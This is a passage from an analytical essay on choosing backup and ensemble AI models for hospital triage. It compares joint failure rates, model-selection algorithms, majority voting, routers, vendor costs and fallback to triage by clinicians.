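Ranking the models by accuracy selects B to pair with A. But B fails on 18 of the 30 cases that A gets wrong, so the pair fails on 1.8% of all cases even if the software detects every failure of A. C is the choice if we instead minimize either correlation with A or the number of joint failures, and A and C fail together on 0.6% of cases.

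Choosing by minimum correlation would give a worse result if the list included a fifth model that fails on 200 cases and shares nine of those failures with A. Its correlation with A is only 0.04, so it would be chosen over C, and step 3 is meant to remove such models.

The test is large enough to reject B. Of A's 30 failures, B shares 18 and C shares 6. Even if B and C never fail on the same one of these cases, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. The difference between C's 6 shared failures and D's 9 could easily be due to chance.

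The hospital then runs A, C and D on 200 stress cases, including records from past epidemics and notes with missing information. A and C fail together on 14 of them (7%), and A and D on 8 (4%), so D is now the better backup. Again, this difference could be due to chance. A paired test reaches the usual 5% significance level only if C also fails on all 8 cases where A and D fail together.

Adding up all 1,200 cases gives 20 joint failures for C and 17 for D, but that total depends on how many stress cases the hospital happened to collect. It makes more sense to ask how common such cases will be. If s is the share of future cases that resemble the stress set, the joint failure rates are

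- A and C: 0.6% × (1 − s) + 7% × s
- A and D: 0.9% × (1 − s) + 4% × s.

They are equal when s is 1/11, or about 9%, so an epidemic lasting five weeks a year is enough to make D the better choice. Per 1,000 cases, D has three more joint failures than C in ordinary weeks and 30 fewer during the epidemic.

I expect most hospitals would prefer D even if s is somewhat lower, because failures do more harm when the wards are already full. D is also more accurate by itself. If a government order switched A off for 19 days and the hospital triaged 50 patients a day, C would make about 15 more mistakes than D.

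### Algorithms that select models

A hospital with four candidate models can count the joint failures of every pair. But a buyer choosing five models out of 38 has 501,942 possible sets, so researchers have developed algorithms for finding good ones.

Turkmen and colleagues choose models using mutual information, which measures how much the models' answers reduce uncertainty about the right answer. Their algorithm starts with the most informative single model. It then repeatedly adds the model whose answers would most reduce the uncertainty that remains given the answers of the models already chosen, until the set is large enough. This algorithm is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next step each time, so it can miss the best overall set.

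On the true-or-false medical questions, the algorithm first chose GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then models from three other developers. The five models' combined answer was wrong on 16.3% of questions, compared with 17.0% for a set chosen by accuracy alone. But GPT-5-chat by itself was wrong on 16.9% in one run, so adding the other four models reduced the error rate by only about 0.6 percentage points.

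A simpler rule that rewarded accuracy and penalised similar answers did worse, with about 17.3% of answers wrong. The second model it chose was Llama 3.1 8B, which was right on only 66% of questions. A quality floor prevents such choices by excluding models with low accuracy.

The mutual-information algorithm also needs a lot of data, because it counts how often each pattern of answers occurs. Five models can give 32 patterns of true-or-false answers, and twelve can give 4,096. With 1,000 labelled cases, a hospital would not see most of those 4,096 patterns. Even with over 6,000 cases for these counts, Turkmen and colleagues got worse results from combining all twelve models than from combining five.

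*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) scores each team of three models by its average accuracy, plus small bonuses if its members fail on different questions and assign different probabilities to the answer options. With 11 small models and seven benchmarks, the selected teams were right on 75.52% of questions. Teams selected by accuracy alone scored 74.72%, and random teams scored 71.94%. Selecting by accuracy alone therefore gave more than three quarters of the improvement over random selection.

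Still, accuracy alone can be a poor guide. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), selecting by accuracy did badly on competition mathematics, while selecting for diversity did badly on MMLU-Pro. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) that the best sets of forecasting models were both accurate and diverse. Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its forecasts were less correlated with those of other leading models.

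Tieman and Markou's compression measure requires no labelled cases. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, they selected the 200 five-model sets whose members wrote most differently and compared them with other sets of similar accuracy. Under a majority vote, the selected sets gave fewer wrong answers per 100 questions (11.4 versus 12.7) and slightly more right answers (72.4 versus 71.6). On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority.

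When Tieman and Markou required four of the five models to agree, the selected sets answered fewer questions than similar sets and were right about as often when they did answer. When both answered the same share of questions, the selected sets gave no fewer wrong answers. Because the comparison is with similar sets, it doesn't show that a vote beats the best single model.

### Votes against the best single model

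For each of three benchmarks, Kim formed every possible set of three from 20 to 30 models and compared each set's majority vote with its best member. Most votes failed this harder test.

| Benchmark | Votes that beat the best member | Votes that beat the member that looked best on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 9.95% | 16.15% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 4.68% | 12.81% |
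| MuSiQue (questions about documents) | 0.61% | 3.42% |

The last column is fairer to voting, because a buyer doesn't know for certain which model is best. Even so, at least five in six votes failed to beat the model the buyer would have picked. In every set, another member was sometimes right when the best one was wrong, but the two weaker members outvoted the best one's correct answers about three to four times as often as they corrected its wrong ones.

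In the hospital example, a vote of A, C and D fails whenever at least two of them fail. The vote therefore fails less often than A alone only if the number of cases on which C and D both fail is less than 15 plus twice the number on which all three fail. Sets that pass such a test are rare, and several common measures of diversity don't help to find them. Kim found that one of these measures, the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, was almost perfectly correlated with low accuracy.

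Chen obtained similar results with all 455 possible sets of three models drawn from 15. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the set's best model on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. Mixing helped when the models were about equally good. Chen took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared votes among different models with votes among repeated answers from the best one. With three answers per vote, the mixed vote was about 2.7 points more accurate. The gain ranged from 1 to 5 points depending on how Chen divided the data. A similar test on MATH-500 showed a gain of 2 points, which could be due to chance.

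This result supports diversity at matched quality, but it compares two kinds of vote, so it doesn't show that the mixed vote beats a single answer from the best model.

Marjanović and colleagues provide evidence against mixing vendors. They tried eight ways of selecting sets from 23 models on three difficult science benchmarks, and adding models nearly always lowered accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, the best accuracy rose from 29.4% with one answer per model to 32.2% with a vote among five answers from the same model. Nearly all votes among different models were less accurate than a vote among repeated answers from their best member. Sets of models from one family came closest to the accuracy of their best member and sometimes exceeded it.

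But a family of mediocre models can beat its best member and still be worse than a stronger model outside it. The 23 models ranged from 2 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, so many of the sets mixed very unequal models. The study is a good reason not to add vendors to a vote just for variety. It is less relevant to failover, where a weak backup can't outvote a strong main model.

A hospital that already pays for several models can have a clinician review the cases on which they disagree, instead of settling those cases by vote. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), a vote of seven models was right on 88.6% of questions, while the best single model was right on 95.3%. The paper recommends collecting independent answers and then deciding the disputed cases on their merits.

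*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a way to find suspicious answers without having the second model answer the question. Software feeds the first model's answer to the second model and measures how improbable the wording is under the second model's probabilities. An improbable answer goes to a person or a stronger model. This could help a failover pair detect wrong answers, but it is unlikely to catch mistakes that both models share, and many vendors don't supply the probabilities it requires.

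### What routers achieve

A perfect router would beat the best single model by that model's failure rate minus the joint failure rate of the whole set. Real routers capture little of this gain. Chen trained one on questions from several subjects, and it answered 90.6% of new questions correctly, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. The router therefore captured about 9% of the possible gain, but the 95% interval runs from −67% to 50%, so it may well be less accurate than the best single model.

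Three stronger routers did no better. Two scored below the best single model, and the third, GPT-5-mini given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to that model.

Routers did somewhat better in *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which compared ten methods on 21 datasets with 33 models. In the averages that *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes from it, the best single model scored 68.01, the best router 71.94 and a perfect router 91.64. The best router therefore achieved about 17% of the possible gain over the best single model. Another router scored 61.33, below the best single model, and several methods, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

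Better training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routers on five benchmarks, and the best remained 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below a perfect router. One of the strongest simply looked up similar past questions and chose the model that had done best on them. About ten times as much training data, combined with larger and better-tuned software for reading the questions, added 1.24 points on average.

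Part of the gap could be luck, because a model that fails on a question once may succeed on the next try. Lu and colleagues checked this on one benchmark by asking each question ten times and using the majority result, and about 93% of the gap remained. They think routers mostly learn which models are good overall and can't predict from a question alone which model will get it right.

Routers also depend on the workload. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat the best single model on accuracy alone when the questions were unlike those in the router's training data. A hospital that wants a router should therefore include it in the stress test. Routers can still save money by sending easy requests to cheap models, but that is a different goal from making joint failures rarer.

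### What a second model costs

A second vendor means another contract, another security review and another set of prompts and tests to maintain. Patient data can also leak from one more place. If each vendor independently has a 1% chance of a leak a year, using both raises the chance of at least one leak to almost 2%. The hospital faces this risk even if it sends data to the backup only during tests, unless it first removes everything that identifies patients.

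Switching models also takes a lot of work. In the VentureBeat survey that Marshall reported, 70% of companies that had swapped a model needed weeks or more of extra work. If each model lasts fourteen months, a hospital with two models faces about 1.7 swaps a year, compared with 0.9 for a hospital with one. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a company's own examples, adds to the work. Ren Zhang told VentureBeat that PayPal decided to do less fine-tuning because a specialist team has to repeat it for every new model. The survey was about replacing models, so it gives only a rough idea of how much work it takes to keep a tested backup.

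The hospital can compare these costs with the number of failures that a backup prevents. As the backup, D prevents at most 21 of A's 30 failures per 1,000 cases, or 420 a year for 20,000 patients. If the software detects only half of A's failures, D prevents 210 a year.

The hospital should probably spend its money on improving detection before adding a third model. A and D share nine failures, and C gets between three and nine of those right, depending on how many all three models get wrong. If the software still detects only half of A's failures, adding C prevents at most 90 failures a year. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 90% with the existing pair would prevent 168.

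### The fallback without a foundation model

A hospital's closest equivalent to cash is triage by nurses and doctors using a written protocol, which keeps working when a vendor has an outage or a government orders a model switched off. Clinicians make mistakes too, so the hospital should test them on the same cases as the models and count the cases that clinicians and models both get wrong.

Unlike cash, staff have limited capacity. The hospital triages about 20,000 patients a year, or 55 a day. A and D fail together on about one patient every two days, which staff can easily handle if the software detects the failure. If both models are unavailable, staff must triage all 55 patients manually. The hospital therefore has to plan its fallback for a complete outage and decide in advance which patients can wait.

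Staff also need to practise triage by hand. If they triage a random sample of patients every week without seeing the model's answer, they keep the skill and produce new labelled cases for the next retest. A sample of 5% of patients gives about 1,000 cases a year. A clinician would still have to check the labels later against what happened to the patients.

Unlike Tobin's investor, a hospital can't always choose its models independently of the fallback, because the fallback may handle only some kinds of case. Suppose staff can recognise an epidemic and triage all the affected patients themselves. The models then receive only ordinary cases, and C, which shares six failures with A instead of nine, may again be the better backup. The hospital should decide who handles epidemic cases before it chooses between C and D.
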